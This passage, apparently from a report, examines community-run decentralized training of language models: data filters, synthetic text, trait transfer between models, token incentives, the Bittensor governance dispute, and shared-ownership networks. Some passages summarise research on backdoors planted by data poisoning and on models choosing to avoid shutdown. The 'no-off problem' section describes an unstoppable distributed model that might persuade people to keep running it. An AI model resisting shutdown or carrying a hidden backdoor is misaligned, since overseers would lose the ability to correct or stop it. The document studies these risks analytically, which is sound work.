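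Checking contributors one at a time may not be enough either. *Sequential Data Poisoning in LLM Post-Training* (2026) reports that attacks on two successive stages of post-training did little separately but together planted a working backdoor. None of these studies tested an attack on a live public run, so the risk to a model like Covenant-72B is hard to estimate.

### Token payments and approved participants

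Tokens give people a reason to contribute expensive hardware to a model they may not care about. On Bittensor, where Covenant-72B ran, validators post nodes' scores to the blockchain, and the network pays the nodes accordingly. Gauntlet squares the amount by which a node's score exceeds the minimum, which favors large operators. If that amount were proportional to the node's number of chips, one node with ten chips would earn 10² = 100 units, while ten nodes with one chip each would earn 10 in all. Lidin and colleagues chose this rule to encourage fewer, stronger nodes. It also discourages people from registering many times.

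Bittensor's earlier pretraining contest gave everything to the winner, which Quinque and colleagues say encouraged people to hoard their models. They instead pay in proportion to the work done. Payment rules clearly affect how people behave, but all of these rules reward computation or reductions in loss, and none rewards care about what the model will say. An attacker whose updates lower the loss would be paid for them.

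Organizers can instead admit only approved participants, as Prime Intellect did for INTELLECT-1 and Nous Research did for Consilience. An organizer who knows the participants can ask what went wrong, permanently exclude someone, and prevent one person from posing as many. This is practical for runs of the current size, such as Covenant-72B, which had only dozens of participants. But it also lets the organizer reject people for their views as easily as for their hardware. Approved participants can still be careless or dishonest, so some checks remain necessary.

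Anyone with suitable hardware could apply to join the Pluralis-8B training run, but a central service verified each node's software before admitting it, and only Pluralis's machines averaged the weights. Avraham and colleagues say the run "was not decentralized". INTELLECT-2 also updated weights only on trusted machines, while untrusted contributors generated rollouts.

For a community that cares mainly about its model's values, INTELLECT-2's division of labor is probably the best of these options. Members can read a sample of the rollouts and argue about them, which they cannot do with an update of billions of numbers. But whoever runs the trusted machines could change the model without the contributors noticing.

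## Where a model's values come from

Most of a model's values come from ordinary decisions about which text to train on, which answers to imitate and what to reward. The organizers of a training run make these decisions themselves or, very often, adopt someone else's. Sabotage is probably a minor source of a model's values.

### Source text and filters

Most of the text in the decentralized pretraining runs came from Common Crawl, a public archive of web pages. Much of the archive is advertising, keyword lists and other junk, and nobody could read it all, so organizers use collections that others have already filtered. Lidin and colleagues took almost all of Covenant-72B's text from a collection called DCLM, and Avraham and colleagues used one called FineWeb-Edu for Pluralis-8B. The last filter for each collection kept only about a tenth of the text it was applied to, so these two filters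 largely determined the models' training text.

*DataComp-LM* (2024) describes DCLM's filter, a small program called a classifier that learned from 400,000 examples. Half were random web pages, which served as examples of ordinary text, and the other half served as examples of good text. About 100,000 of the good examples came from OpenHermes 2.5, a collection of instructions with answers. The rest came from Explain Like I'm Five, a section of Reddit where people ask for simple explanations. Each Reddit example paired a question with its highest-voted answer. The classifier learned which words and pairs of words distinguish the two halves, then scored every page by its resemblance to the good half. DCLM's makers kept the top 10 percent of pages.

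*Towards Scalable Data Diversification for Language Model Pretraining via Leverage Score Sampling* (2026) notes that OpenHermes 2.5 is synthetic, meaning that AI models wrote it. GPT-4 reportedly wrote much of it. If so, pages that sounded like OpenAI's assistant or like a popular explanation on Reddit were more likely to enter Covenant-72B's training data.

DCLM chose these examples for their effect on test scores, not for their values. It trained 7-billion-parameter models on text selected in different ways and compared their average scores on a set of tests. The model scored 41.0 when the text was selected using DCLM's mixture of examples, 37.5 using a mixture of Wikipedia, books and web pages like the one used for GPT-3, and 35.7 using Wikipedia.

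A filter that raises exam scores can still favor some kinds of text over others. *Prior-based Noisy Text Data Filtering* (2025) repeated DCLM's setup and examined the extreme cases. The random web pages include a lot of well-written text, and the paper suggests that the classifier may have learned to treat news articles as low quality because they don't look like questions and answers. If so, Covenant-72B was trained on a lot of explanatory text and relatively little news reporting.

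A company's model directly judged web pages for FineWeb-Edu. *The FineWeb Datasets* (2024) reports that Meta's Llama-3-70B-Instruct rated 460,000 pages from 0 to 5 for educational value. *Adapting English Quality Classifiers for Multilingual LLM Pretraining Data Selection* (2026) reproduces Llama's instructions, which gave a page its first point for some basic information on an educational topic, even among advertisements, its third for introducing key concepts from school curricula, and its fifth for being outstanding teaching material for primary or grade school. A smaller model learned to imitate these ratings and then scored all 15 trillion tokens of FineWeb, the larger collection. Pages that scored at least 3 became FineWeb-Edu, which has 1.3 trillion tokens.

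As its makers intended, the FineWeb-Edu filter raised a 1.7-billion-parameter model's scores from 33 to 37 percent on MMLU and from 46 to 57 percent on science questions. But it also increased the share of text about education, history, culture and politics, and reduced the share about business, law, entertainment and travel. Models trained on FineWeb-Edu were better than those trained on FineWeb at predicting Wikipedia, academic papers and code, but worse at predicting Reddit posts, tweets in African American English and posts from 4chan, a message board known for abuse. A community may want to exclude 4chan, but the same filter also removed other ways of speaking, much like the block list that BigScience criticized.

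Companies' models therefore helped choose the text for these two runs. Their influence was limited, because people wrote most of the pages and Meta's Llama rated them for usefulness in school, not for their opinions. But Pluralis still relied on a model that imitates Llama to decide whether a page about a strike or a folk remedy is educational.

A community could do the rating itself. At one minute per page, rating 460,000 pages would take about 7,700 hours, or six and a half hours for each of BigScience's 1,200 participants. Applying the finished filter to FineWeb took 6,000 hours on H100 chips. Training Covenant-72B took about 260,000 hours on faster chips, based on the earlier estimates of nodes and running time. So any group that can pretrain a large model has the resources to make a filter that reflects its community's own judgment, but none of the four large runs appears to have made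 one.

Nous Research's Consilience came closest to avoiding companies' models in its training data. According to Lidin and colleagues, its text came from FineWeb, a multilingual version of FineWeb, and a collection of code. FineWeb's own filters are fixed rules, such as dropping pages on which few lines end in punctuation. Consilience also scored no better than chance on the MMLU exam. For its next models, Nous Research planned a mixture that includes both FineWeb-Edu and DCLM, so it apparently decided that higher exam scores justified relying on other models' judgment.

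### Synthetic text and example answers

Organizers also decide how much text written by AI models to add. The last 14 billion tokens of Covenant-72B's pretraining included about 20 percent synthetic web text, in addition to the instructions with answers. This final stage used little more than 1 percent of all the tokens, but it raised the MMLU score from 62.5 to 67.1 percent, while several other scores fell slightly. Text used at the end of pretraining can evidently have a disproportionate effect.

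Some synthetic text gets into training data without anyone choosing it. *The uneven rise of AI-generated web content* (2026) estimates that about one in four crawlable web pages contained AI-generated text in August 2026. FineWeb contains pages collected as late as 2024, more than a year after ChatGPT appeared, and a group that wants newer text will collect much more AI-generated text.

A base model may pick up an assistant's habits this way. *Base LLMs refuse too*, a 2024 forum post, reports that base models refused 48 percent of harmful requests and their chat versions refused 90 percent, while both refused only 3 percent of harmless ones. In two of the models, chat training seemed to strengthen a refusal mechanism that the base model already had. LLaMA 1 7B, whose training text is older than ChatGPT, was an exception.

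Commenters on *Base LLMs refuse too* offer two other explanations for these refusals. One points out that the companies probably did not train these base models on unfiltered web text, and that Alibaba deliberately put instruction data into a later version of one of them. Another argues that the prompts introduced the speaker as an assistant, and assistants often refuse such requests, so a good predictor of text would predict a refusal. Under either explanation, a base model can already have learned some norms of behavior.

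The effect of example answers is easier to trace. *Who Put the I in AI?* (Šekrst, 2026) follows the stock sentences in which assistants deny being conscious through the training of OLMo 2, whose developers published its data. These sentences were almost absent from the 4 trillion tokens of pretraining text but common in the example dialogues, which had only about 0.6 billion tokens, or 0.015 percent as much text. Training the model to imitate these dialogues was enough to make it talk about itself as an AI by default. Šekrst notes that, unlike the text in a web crawl, every sentence in a set of example dialogues is there because somebody decided to include it.

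In the community runs, the example answers used to train the assistant usually came from outside the project. Covenant AI made its chat version from open collections of conversations and tasks, filtered by format. Prime Intellect relied on Llama 3.1 405B for INTELLECT-1's assistant and on DeepSeek-R1-0528 for many of INTELLECT-3's examples. Using outside examples saves a small group a lot of writing, but the group also accepts other people's answers to questions it may never have discussed.

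### Rewards and system instructions

Prime Intellect rewarded INTELLECT-2 and INTELLECT-3 for skills such as math and coding, but not for what they refused or favored. It therefore left INTELLECT-2 with roughly the values Alibaba had given it, apart from possible side effects of the training.

System instructions, the directions an operator places before a conversation, come last. They might tell the model to be brief or to avoid medical advice. Anyone who runs an open model can rewrite them in minutes at no cost. The layout of the text also affects how a model behaves. When Šekrst removed the markers that announce an assistant's turn, the post-trained models mostly behaved like base models again. Removing the markers changed how the models described themselves more than any rewording of the question did. The models had at most 1.4 billion parameters, and larger ones with more post-training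 may be steadier. But the finding raises the possibility that post-training attaches values to one role and leaves the rest of the model mostly unchanged.

### How much pretraining text matters

If post-training changes a model only superficially, a community has a stronger reason to control pretraining. Two experiments from 2026 tested how much pretraining text shapes an assistant's later choices, and their results differ on when that text must be added.

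In *Alignment Pretraining* (2026), Tice, Radmard and colleagues trained four models with 6.9 billion parameters on about 550 billion tokens each, mostly from DCLM. They trained one model on the ordinary text and another on text with most discussion of AI removed. They trained the other two on the ordinary text plus about 1 percent of synthetic documents, which showed AI systems behaving badly for one model and well for the other. The team then gave each model thousands of situations with two possible actions, such as accepting or avoiding a shutdown, and counted how often it chose the bad one. Situations drawn from articles had matching synthetic documents, but those drawn from textbooks did not.

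| Pretraining text | Bad choices, article questions | Bad choices, textbook questions |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 45% | 40% |
| Most discussion of AI removed | 31% | 22% |
| Documents about badly behaved AI added | 51% | 40% |
| Documents about well-behaved AI added | 9% | 6% |

Adding good examples helped far more than removing bad ones, and it helped on questions that no document had covered. After identical post-training, and with a system instruction to be helpful, honest and harmless, the model trained with good examples still made the bad choice 9 percent of the time, versus 34 percent for the ordinary model.

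A community may not have to start from scratch, however. The team also trained the finished ordinary model on 1 billion more tokens, half of them from good examples. After post-training, that model made bad choices 15.2 percent of the time, compared with 13.2 percent for the model trained on good examples throughout. The extra training took less than 0.2 percent of the computation used for pretraining.

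Oddly, after post-training, the model that had read about badly behaved AI made fewer bad choices than the ordinary one, so cleaner text does not always produce better behavior. Good examples in pretraining also failed to protect models from a known problem in which training on a narrow set of unsafe answers makes a model behave badly in general, so values from pretraining can evidently be fragile too.

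Minder, Moskvoretskii and colleagues (2026), in *Synthetic Persona Pretraining*, found a much larger benefit from starting early. They wrote a constitution, a list of principles for an assistant, and had an Alibaba model write short first-person comments, based on those principles, on about a tenth of the pretraining documents. The comments added only 0.55 percent to the text. They trained several models with 3 billion parameters on the comments throughout pretraining, which covered 500 billion tokens, and another on the same comments only in the final stage. All the models had the same post-training.

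The models trained on the comments from the start followed the constitution best. They also made fewer risky choices in moral dilemmas that their training had not covered, and ranked truthfulness and justice highest among 16 values, while the other models ranked learning and creativity highest. Adding the comments late made the model harder to trick into answering harmful requests but did not improve its choices in the dilemmas. Adding them from the start improved results on the dilemmas by about 4 points for a 1.7-billion-parameter model trained on 100 billion tokens, and by 19 points for the larger model.

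The results may disagree because the tests differed. Tice and colleagues asked about the same kinds of AI risk that their documents described, while Minder and colleagues used dilemmas further from the training text. Late training may be enough for situations that a community can foresee, and early training may help with unexpected ones. This is a guess, since the teams also used different kinds of text and post-training, and neither tested a model anywhere near the size of Covenant-72B.

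Both teams relied on companies' models to generate their value-laden text. Tice and colleagues produced about 15 million documents with models including GPT-5 Mini and Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite. A community could write its own constitution, as Minder and colleagues did, but a few hundred members could not write 50 million comments by hand.

### Traits that pass from teacher to student

A model trained on another model's writing can pick up that model's preferences even after people delete the parts they can see are unwanted. Cloud and colleagues first reported this effect, called "subliminal learning", in 2025. They gave a teacher model a preference for owls, had it write sequences of numbers, and removed anything suspicious. A student model trained on the remaining numbers came to prefer owls too. The effect did not appear when teacher and student started from different random weights, which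 suggested that a community could avoid it by choosing an unrelated teacher.

In *Tracing Subliminal Learning Through Pretraining*, Tang, Anand and Paulo (2026) found that an unrelated teacher weakens the effect but doesn't eliminate it. They trained small base models under many combinations of settings, and for each combination compared students of a biased teacher with control students of an unbiased one. The table shows how often a student became more likely to name the favored animal than every control student and, when one did, how large the difference typically was.

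| Teacher and student | Students above every control | Typical gain, percentage points |
|---|---|---|
| Same model (Pythia) | 97% | 35.3 |
| Same starting weights, text in a different order (Pythia) | 47% | 6.0 |
| Different starting weights and order (Pythia) | 19% | 0.8 |
| Different starting weights and text (OLMo) | 37% | 2.5 |
| One Pythia, one OLMo | 14% | 2.5 |

In the last row, 774 students beat every control, while chance would rarely have produced more than 229. This is partly because a biased teacher uses some numbers more often than others. These frequencies alone accounted for 40 to 92 percent of the effect in Pythia, but much less in OLMo.

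More data makes the problem worse. Dong, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Scaling Model-Generated Distillation Data Can Make Latent Teacher Traits More Recoverable*, instructed a teacher model to be evil and had it write examples on unrelated subjects. Students trained on 10,000 examples answered 10.7 percent of test questions unsafely, rising to 23.0 percent with 20,000 examples and 33.7 percent with 40,000. The rate for students of an ordinary teacher was 2.0 percent. A group that tests a small sample of its data before using all of it could therefore miss a serious problem.

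INTELLECT-1 may be more likely than INTELLECT-3 to have inherited hidden traits from its teacher model. Tang and colleagues found that traits passed more reliably, and with less training, when the student learned from the teacher's probabilities for each next token instead of from finished text. Prime Intellect trained INTELLECT-1 in a similar way, using Llama's predictions. INTELLECT-3 learned from DeepSeek's written answers, and its weights came from a company other than DeepSeek. *Subliminal Learning as Trait-Direction Drift* (2026) found much weaker transfer between different models. Nobody has shown that either model inherited a hidden trait, and findings about a preference for owls in a tiny model may not apply to a political leaning in a large one.

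The riskiest common practice is probably to download a company's base model and train it on answers from the same company's chat model, because teacher and student then share their weights. *Defence against the dark arts of distillation* (Egan, Gilligan-Lee and colleagues, 2026) describes a possible defense for this case, which compares the weight changes that several datasets from one teacher produce. The skills differ between datasets, but a hidden trait pushes the weights in the same direction each time. The researchers could find that direction without knowing the trait in advance, amplify it to see what the trait was, and then remove it with almost no loss of skill. So far they have shown this for a model's animal preferences.

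### Hermes and the meaning of "neutral"

Nous Research's Hermes line shows how much a group can shape a model without pretraining it. Nous Research describes Hermes 4.3 as "neutrally-aligned" and says it scores best of any popular model, open or closed, on RefusalBench, which tests how willingly models answer requests that others often refuse. It published all the answers and their scores. ByteDance chose the pretraining text for this model, so Nous Research achieved its aim through post-training alone. A comparison with ByteDance's own assistant, built on the same base, would show how much Nous Research's training changed the model.

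Nous Research explains the RefusalBench result as the model being helpful and aligned to the user's values, but this is a decision about whose values count, and it is not always neutral. A model that helps one person write an essay against abortion and another write one in favor can reasonably be called neutral. But if a man asks how to read his wife's messages without her knowing, the model cannot be neutral, because answering serves him and refusing serves her. A model that always answers sides with the user in such cases.

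A refusal score also leaves out most of what people mean by values. A model that answered every political question with the same slant would still score well. If ByteDance's choice of text gave the base model such a slant, RefusalBench would not reveal it. The score is good evidence that Nous Research got the willingness to answer that it wanted. Many communities would reasonably want something else. A group of school boards, for example, might prefer a model that refuses more.

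### Does a community need to pretrain?

Hermes shows that post-training can change what a model refuses, and Šekrst's results show how few examples it takes to change how a model talks about itself. *Measuring the Assistant's Harmlessness Preferences on the User Turn* (2026) compares the base and post-trained versions of Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.5 when a coin toss decides whether the assistant gets a harmful or a harmless task. The base model treats the coin as fair, while the post-trained model predicts the side that leads to the harmless task. Post-training created that preference or at least brought it out.

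Pretraining from scratch has three possible advantages: control over the text, protection from hidden behavior in a company's weights, and freedom from a supplier. Community runs have so far made little use of their control over the text, since they adopted filters that other people had built with companies' models. The protection from hidden behavior is only partial, because a new model cannot inherit a backdoor from a company's weights but can still pick one up from poisoned web pages, a dishonest contributor or a teacher model. Freedom from a supplier is an advantage regardless of values, and it matters most if companies stop releasing weights.

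The best argument for pretraining is the finding by Minder and colleagues that values added late in training did not carry over to unfamiliar dilemmas. If that holds for large models, a community that only post-trains a company's base model might get the answers it wants in familiar situations, but answers shaped by the company's pretraining in others. But their method also depended on post-training that matched the values in the pretraining text, so even a group that pretrains needs its own example answers. A sensible middle course is to take a released base model, continue its pretraining on text the community has chosen, and then post-train it. The results of Tice and colleagues suggest that this could deliver much of the benefit for a tiny fraction of the cost.

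The table shows who chose the data for each of the main models, who set the goals for its behavior, who or what judged its rewards, and which other models taught it or helped select its text. A dash means that no such stage or model is known. Consilience comes closest to independence, but mainly because it never became an assistant. Models from outside the project influenced every assistant in the table.

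| Model | Data | Behavior goals | Judge of rewards | Other models involved |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| INTELLECT-1 | Prime Intellect, from public collections | implied by example answers and Llama's predictions | unclear | Llama 3.1 405B |
| Consilience 40B | Nous Research, from collections including FineWeb | – | – | – |
| Covenant-72B and its chat version | Covenant AI, mostly from DCLM | implied by open instruction collections | – | reportedly GPT-4, through DCLM's filter; writers of synthetic text |
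| Pluralis-8B | Pluralis, from FineWeb-Edu | – | – | Llama 3 70B, through the filter |
| INTELLECT-2 | Alibaba for the starting model; Prime Intellect for the tasks | Alibaba; Prime Intellect for answer length | programs | QwQ-32B, as starting model |
| INTELLECT-3 | Zhipu for the base model; Prime Intellect for examples and tasks | largely implied by example answers | programs, with a small language model rechecking math | GLM-4.5-Air-Base, as starting model; DeepSeek-R1-0528, as teacher |
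| Hermes 4.3 | ByteDance for the base model; Nous Research for post-training | Nous Research | unclear | Seed-OSS-36B-Base, as starting model; any teachers unclear |

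## Who controls a run and who answers for it

In the largest community runs, a small core team chose the text, example answers and rewards, while outside contributors mostly supplied computing power.

| Run | Who chose the model, data and code | Who admitted nodes | Who could stop the run |
|---|---|---|---|
| BLOOM | BigScience's working groups | no outside nodes | the project and the supercomputer's operators |
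| INTELLECT-1 | Prime Intellect | Prime Intellect | Prime Intellect |
| Consilience 40B | Nous Research | Nous Research | Nous Research |
| INTELLECT-2 | Prime Intellect, starting from Alibaba's model | open to suitable machines | Prime Intellect, which ran the trainer |
| Covenant-72B | Covenant AI | open to suitable machines | probably Covenant AI |
| Pluralis-8B | Pluralis | Pluralis, up to a cap | Pluralis, which ran the first and last stages |

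The last column is partly inferred from who ran the essential parts of each run. Clark (2026) notes in *ImportAI 449* that Gauntlet, Covenant AI's own software, coordinated the training of Covenant-72B.

Contributors could always withdraw their machines. This gave the few large operators in the Covenant-72B run some influence, but a gamer who lent one graphics card to Pluralis-8B had almost none.

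Control over the finished models is shared more widely. Prime Intellect, Nous Research and Covenant AI published the weights of their models, so anyone can run or alter them, including people who contributed nothing to the training.

Core teams have good reasons to keep technical decisions to themselves. When many nodes drop out at once, for example, somebody has to decide quickly whether to go back to a saved copy of the model. But a group could leave such decisions to engineers and still vote on what the model should refuse to do. None of the decentralized runs appears to have held such a vote.

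Nous Research's *Announcing Nous Psyche on Solana* presents the Psyche network as an "antidote" to a few corporations controlling superintelligence. It also says that Nous Research will admit only approved machines at first and open the network to others later, and that the company plans to train its own next models there. Psyche's design also allows other groups to start runs. A community that wants to set a model's values would do better to organize its own run than to lend computers to someone else's run.

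### Covenant AI's break with Bittensor

Even an organizer can depend on people it did not choose. Covenant AI trained Covenant-72B on Bittensor, a blockchain network made up of projects called subnets, each with an owner and its own token. The network divides new units of its main token, TAO, among the subnets. According to TAO Daily's *The Bittensor Schism* (2026), Covenant AI ran three subnets: Templar for pretraining, Grail for fine-tuning and reinforcement learning, and Basilica for computing power.

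On April 9, 2026, Covenant AI's founder, Sam Dare, announced that the company was leaving Bittensor. The Block's *'It is decentralization theatre'* (2026) reported his central claim, that Bittensor's co-founder Jacob Steeves still controlled the network despite saying publicly that he no longer ran it. Dare also made four other charges, which Steeves answered the next day, as reported in The Block's *Bittensor co-founder denies suspending subnet emissions after Covenant AI exit* (2026).

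| Dare's charge | Steeves's reply | What is established |
|---|---|---|
| Steeves suspended payments to Covenant AI's subnets | He has no power to do so. He sold some of their tokens, which affects payments as any holder's sale would | Selling a subnet's tokens does lower its payments |
| He took away Covenant AI's control of its chat channels | He briefly stopped Dare from deleting honest criticism, then restored the ability | Steeves did intervene; the reason is disputed |
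| He declared Covenant AI's infrastructure obsolete without any process | He was not sure what this meant, and Dare had retired the channels himself | Little, beyond the two accounts |
| He used large, visible token sales as pressure | The sales were under 1 percent of what he had invested in Dare's teams | Steeves made the sales; his motive is disputed |

The first charge depends on how Bittensor pays its subnets. Gaspar (2026), in *State of Bittensor*, explains that since November 2025 payments had depended on how much TAO investors moved into or out of each subnet, averaged over about 87 days. A large investor could therefore reduce a subnet's income by selling. It may be true both that Steeves had no switch for turning payments off, as he says, and that his sales hurt Covenant AI, as Dare says. If the sales were as small as Steeves says, the damage was probably small too. A subnet owner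 who supported Steeves said that Steeves had sold roughly 5 percent of his holdings, but that figure may be a share of a different total.

Steeves said he sold because the three subnets were not running and were "burning", or destroying, nearly all the rewards meant for contributors. But according to Gaspar, 67 of Bittensor's 128 subnets were burning at least 99 percent of their rewards a week later, so burning alone does not explain why he sold these three subnets' tokens.

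The broader complaint about governance has better support. Bittensor's *Governance* says that changes to the network's basic code go through the Triumvirate, three keys belonging to the Opentensor Foundation, and that there is no on-chain voting. Bittensor's *Release process* says two of the three must approve an upgrade. Before the dispute, Bittensor's documentation called this a "centralized model" that had helped the network get started. Two key holders acting together could presumably stop a subnet's payments by changing the code, but nothing in the published record indicates that they did.

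None of this proves that Steeves personally controlled the Triumvirate. Unchained's *Covenant AI Calls Bittensor 'Decentralization Theatre,' Exits Network as TAO Falls 15%* (2026) reported a claim to that effect from a website called Tao Papers, which published what it called whistleblowers' documents on the day Dare left. The site said that 38 of 41 network upgrades came from infrastructure Steeves controlled, and that the other signers approved them within minutes. Steeves did not address the claim in his first replies.

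Dare's conduct also drew criticism. TAO Daily reported that blockchain records show he sold subnet tokens worth about 37,000 TAO, roughly $10 million, within hours of his announcement. TAO fell from $338 to $285 in two hours, and outside investors in Covenant AI's subnets lost heavily. Steeves accused Dare of "malice and greed" and of trying to use Templar's success to raise money elsewhere.

The sale is a reason to doubt Dare's motives, but it doesn't show that his criticism of the Triumvirate is wrong. Gaspar, who discloses a business interest in Bittensor, writes that Steeves "dispelled" many of the allegations. That is too strong, because Steeves mostly denied them or offered another explanation.

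The network's rules did not protect investors from Covenant AI either. TAO Daily's *Bittensor Community Presses Const on the Conviction Upgrade* reported that nobody could change a subnet's owner key, so the company kept receiving 18 percent of its subnets' payments after it left. Steeves proposed letting token holders take over a subnet by locking up their tokens for long periods. He said his "real error" was not introducing this earlier and that Dare had worked on the idea while at the Opentensor Foundation, according to Index.vn's *Bittensor plots recovery after internal drama crashes TAO token* (2026). Bittensor's *Releases* lists this form of ownership as a July 2026 change and an August rule that a takeover needs 18 percent support, measured by these lockups.

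Bittensor's *Governance Plan* (2026), last updated in August, describes a system that would replace the Triumvirate's sole control but was not yet running. A selected group of up to 20 people could propose changes, and two of the three Triumvirate members would have to approve them. A group of up to 32 voters, drawn from the largest token holders and the owners of the highest-priced subnets, could then block a change with 51 percent of the vote. If they did nothing, the change would take effect. People who supply computing power would get no vote for doing so.

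Covenant-72B survived the quarrel because its weights were already public. This openness protected the model better than Bittensor's governance protected Covenant AI, the organization that made it. Covenant AI's code was public too, and BlockEden's *Bittensor's SN3 Bets the Network on a Trillion-Parameter Training Run* (2026) reported that others could rebuild the organization's infrastructure from what it had published.

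### Prime Intellect becomes a supplier

Prime Intellect has changed more quietly. After two community runs, it trained INTELLECT-3 in a single cluster, and it now mainly sells the means to train and run models. In its 2026 funding announcement, it said it had raised $130 million from investors including the venture arms of Nvidia, Intel and Dell, and that it had more than 6,000 customers and over $100 million in annualized revenue. Palazzolo, in *Neocloud Prime Intellect Acquires Startup To Speed Up Inference*, calls it a "neocloud", a newer kind of company that rents out AI computing, and says a July financing valued it at $1 billion. Prime Intellect has also joined Nvidia's Nemotron Coalition, a group of AI companies that work with Nvidia on open models.

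In its funding announcement, Prime Intellect promises larger clusters and larger reinforcement learning runs but does not mention another community run. It argues that reinforcement learning lets companies train models on their own products and own the result. The financial software company Ramp, for example, used Prime Intellect's service to train a 35-billion-parameter model that finds answers in spreadsheets. Prime Intellect says the model beat Anthropic's Opus at this task.

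For many communities, this service may be more useful than joining a volunteer run. A group of school boards could rent the same tools, choose its own examples and rewards, and keep the model, whereas contributors to INTELLECT-2 only generated answers to tasks that Prime Intellect had chosen.

A paying customer depends on the supplier's prices, terms and priorities, much as a group that builds on Llama depends on Meta. Prime Intellect's investors expect a return, and one of them, Nvidia, also makes most of the chips Prime Intellect's customers use. The company could stop serving small nonprofits, or stop publishing its tools, without breaking a promise to anyone who had helped with its early runs. A community that relies on the company should keep its own copies of the weights, data and training code, and check from time to time that they work on another provider's machines.

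### How a group could choose its model's values

BigScience, the project behind BLOOM, went furthest toward making such choices collectively. Its participants wrote an ethical charter through discussion, aiming for consensus instead of majority votes. The charter names values such as inclusivity, openness and responsibility. These terms are too general to settle many disagreements, because almost everyone supports a value like responsibility.

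The project had more concrete rules for choosing text. According to its paper on BLOOM, three or more participants fluent in a language could add it to the model's list of languages if they agreed to choose sources and guide how the project processed the text. Fluent speakers also set the limits for the quality filters. People who knew a language therefore decided what counted as good writing in it, whereas Pluralis used a filter trained on Llama's ratings.

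BigScience also designed a data governance system in which separate organizations would hold text under agreements with the people who provided it. It ran out of time to set up the international body this required before training began, but it asked specific providers for permission where it could and kept their collections separate until late in the process.

The charter also influenced BLOOM's license, which forbids certain uses, such as giving medical advice. The license lets BigScience object to misuse, but it cannot stop someone who has already downloaded the weights.

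A later experiment, Collective Constitutional AI, involved the public instead of researchers. In 2023 Anthropic and the Collective Intelligence Project, a nonprofit, asked about 1,000 American adults what rules an AI assistant should follow. Participants proposed rules and voted on each other's proposals on Polis, a website that groups people by how they vote. Polis can then score each proposal by multiplying together the share of supporters in each group.

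Suppose one group has 80 members and the other has 20. Ninety percent of the large group and 20 percent of the small group support proposal A, while 70 percent of each group supports proposal B.

| | Support overall | Score across groups |
|---|---|---|
| Proposal A | 76% | 0.9 × 0.2 = 0.18 |
| Proposal B | 70% | 0.7 × 0.7 = 0.49 |

A wins a simple majority vote, but B has a much higher group score. Using the group score protects minorities, but it tends to leave out the questions people disagree on most, so somebody else has to decide how the model handles those.

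Anthropic turned the public's most widely supported proposals into a constitution and trained a small model to follow it. About half of the public constitution's ideas matched those in the one Anthropic had written itself. The public's version put more weight on objectivity and on accessibility for people with disabilities. The model trained on it did as well on language and math tests as one trained on Anthropic's constitution, and it showed less social bias.

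That is a good result for a first attempt, and communities could copy the method. For example, members could vote on the written instructions for a judge model in reinforcement learning. But the participants influenced only one stage. Anthropic chose the base model, edited the proposals, trained the result and kept the weights.

The Meaning Alignment Institute, with funding from OpenAI, interviewed people about their values instead of having them vote on rules. A chatbot interviewed about 500 Americans on what they thought mattered in difficult conversations, such as one with a girl considering an abortion, and then asked them which of the resulting values were wiser. The team used the answers to make a map of values but did not train a model on it.

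All these methods require a way to establish who belongs to the group. One vote per member works for school boards or a language association, but on a permissionless network one person can register under many names. Such networks usually allocate votes by tokens or computing power instead, which gives the largest operators the most votes. A community that wants equal votes therefore needs a list of members, even if it lets anyone contribute computers.

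### Models that no member can take away

Pluralis has proposed giving contributors a share of the model. *Protocol Learning, Decentralized Frontier Risk and the No-Off Problem* (Long, 2024) describes a network that gives members credentials to use the finished model in return for computing power. A member who supplies a tenth of the computation gets a tenth of the credentials and can use or sell them. The model stays divided among many machines and runs only inside the network.

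Long argues that volunteers will not supply enough computers. Folding@home, a volunteer project that simulates proteins, peaked at 1.2 exaFLOPS in 2020, while the chips Meta planned to own by the end of 2024 could deliver about 350 exaFLOPS. Bitcoin miners, who are paid, used an average of about 17 gigawatts in 2022, roughly 70 times the power those chips would need. This is good evidence that payment can attract enormous amounts of equipment, but Bitcoin machines can't train AI models, and AI chips have many other paying uses.

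The credentials have value only if nobody can copy the weights out of the network. Otherwise someone could run the finished model in a datacenter and offer it more cheaply than the network can. Long therefore requires that extracting a usable copy take any person or group at least as much computation as training the model from scratch. Dividing the model, as Pluralis-8B did, is not enough, because people who hold different parts could combine them. The paper leaves the technical solution to later work.

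Suppose a language association supplies 10 percent of the computation for a shared model, and the other members later vote to make it refuse questions about the association's religion. With open weights, the association could keep running the old version. In Long's system, it could object and sell its credentials, but it could not take the model with it. Recovering the weights would take more computation than the original training run, and so more than ten times what the association supplied.

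Long presents the same restriction as a safety benefit, because nobody could remove the model's safeguards and share an altered copy. That is a real advantage over open weights. But the restriction also stops a minority that wants a model with different values, so the system suits investors in a shared service better than communities that want the freedom to disagree. A community that joins anyway should first agree on what happens if its members split.

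### The no-off problem

Long regards what the paper calls the "no-off problem" as the most serious long-term risk of this design. If a company finds that its model is dangerous, a few people can cut the power or disconnect the datacenter. A model spread across a paid network keeps running as long as enough machines stay online to hold every part of it.

Suppose a model has seven stages with 15 machines holding each, and 90 percent of the machines quit at random. The whole model survives if at least one machine remains for every stage, which has a probability of

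(1 − 0.9¹⁵)⁷ ≈ 0.20

With 150 machines per stage, the model would almost certainly survive. A large network might therefore keep running even if a warning persuaded nine out of ten operators to quit.

Money makes this worse, because operators would have to give up the income they earn from the model, and newcomers would have to turn down the chance to replace them. Long also considers a model capable enough to persuade people to keep supplying it with machines, which it could do without being conscious.

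Better protection against bad contributors can make a run harder to stop. If a network checks only some of its contributors' work, outsiders who consider the run dangerous could, at great expense, ruin the training with bad updates. Perfect checks would remove this option. Long says the only way left to stop the run might then be physical, such as cutting communication lines.

Nobody can recall published weights either, as OpenAI pointed out when it withheld GPT-3's. But each copy has an operator, and a court can order that operator to stop. In Long's network, thousands of people might each run a fragment of the model, and none of them could turn it off alone.

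Long still concludes that such networks would reduce the overall danger from advanced AI. Long argues that companies would stop racing each other if cooperation produced better models, and that public training would remove the risk of hidden behavior. The first argument depends on networks outgrowing the largest companies, which has not happened. The second is overstated because, although public data and code make some tampering easier to find, a contributor can still plant a backdoor, as Ersoy and colleagues showed.

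The runs completed so far were far from this danger, because each had an organizer who could stop it. Pluralis-8B was about the size of the smaller network in the example, but Pluralis could have ended training by switching off its own machines. None of the models these runs produced was close to the strongest of its time either.

In Transformer's *Decentralized training isn't a policy nightmare — yet*, Lennart Heim and Konstantin Pilz, who study how governments can oversee AI computing, say that only around a dozen companies own enough datacenter computing power to train a frontier model, even across several sites. Cloud companies also know which customers rent large amounts. According to the same article, a shift to reinforcement learning could make future training harder to monitor.

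### Who answers for harm

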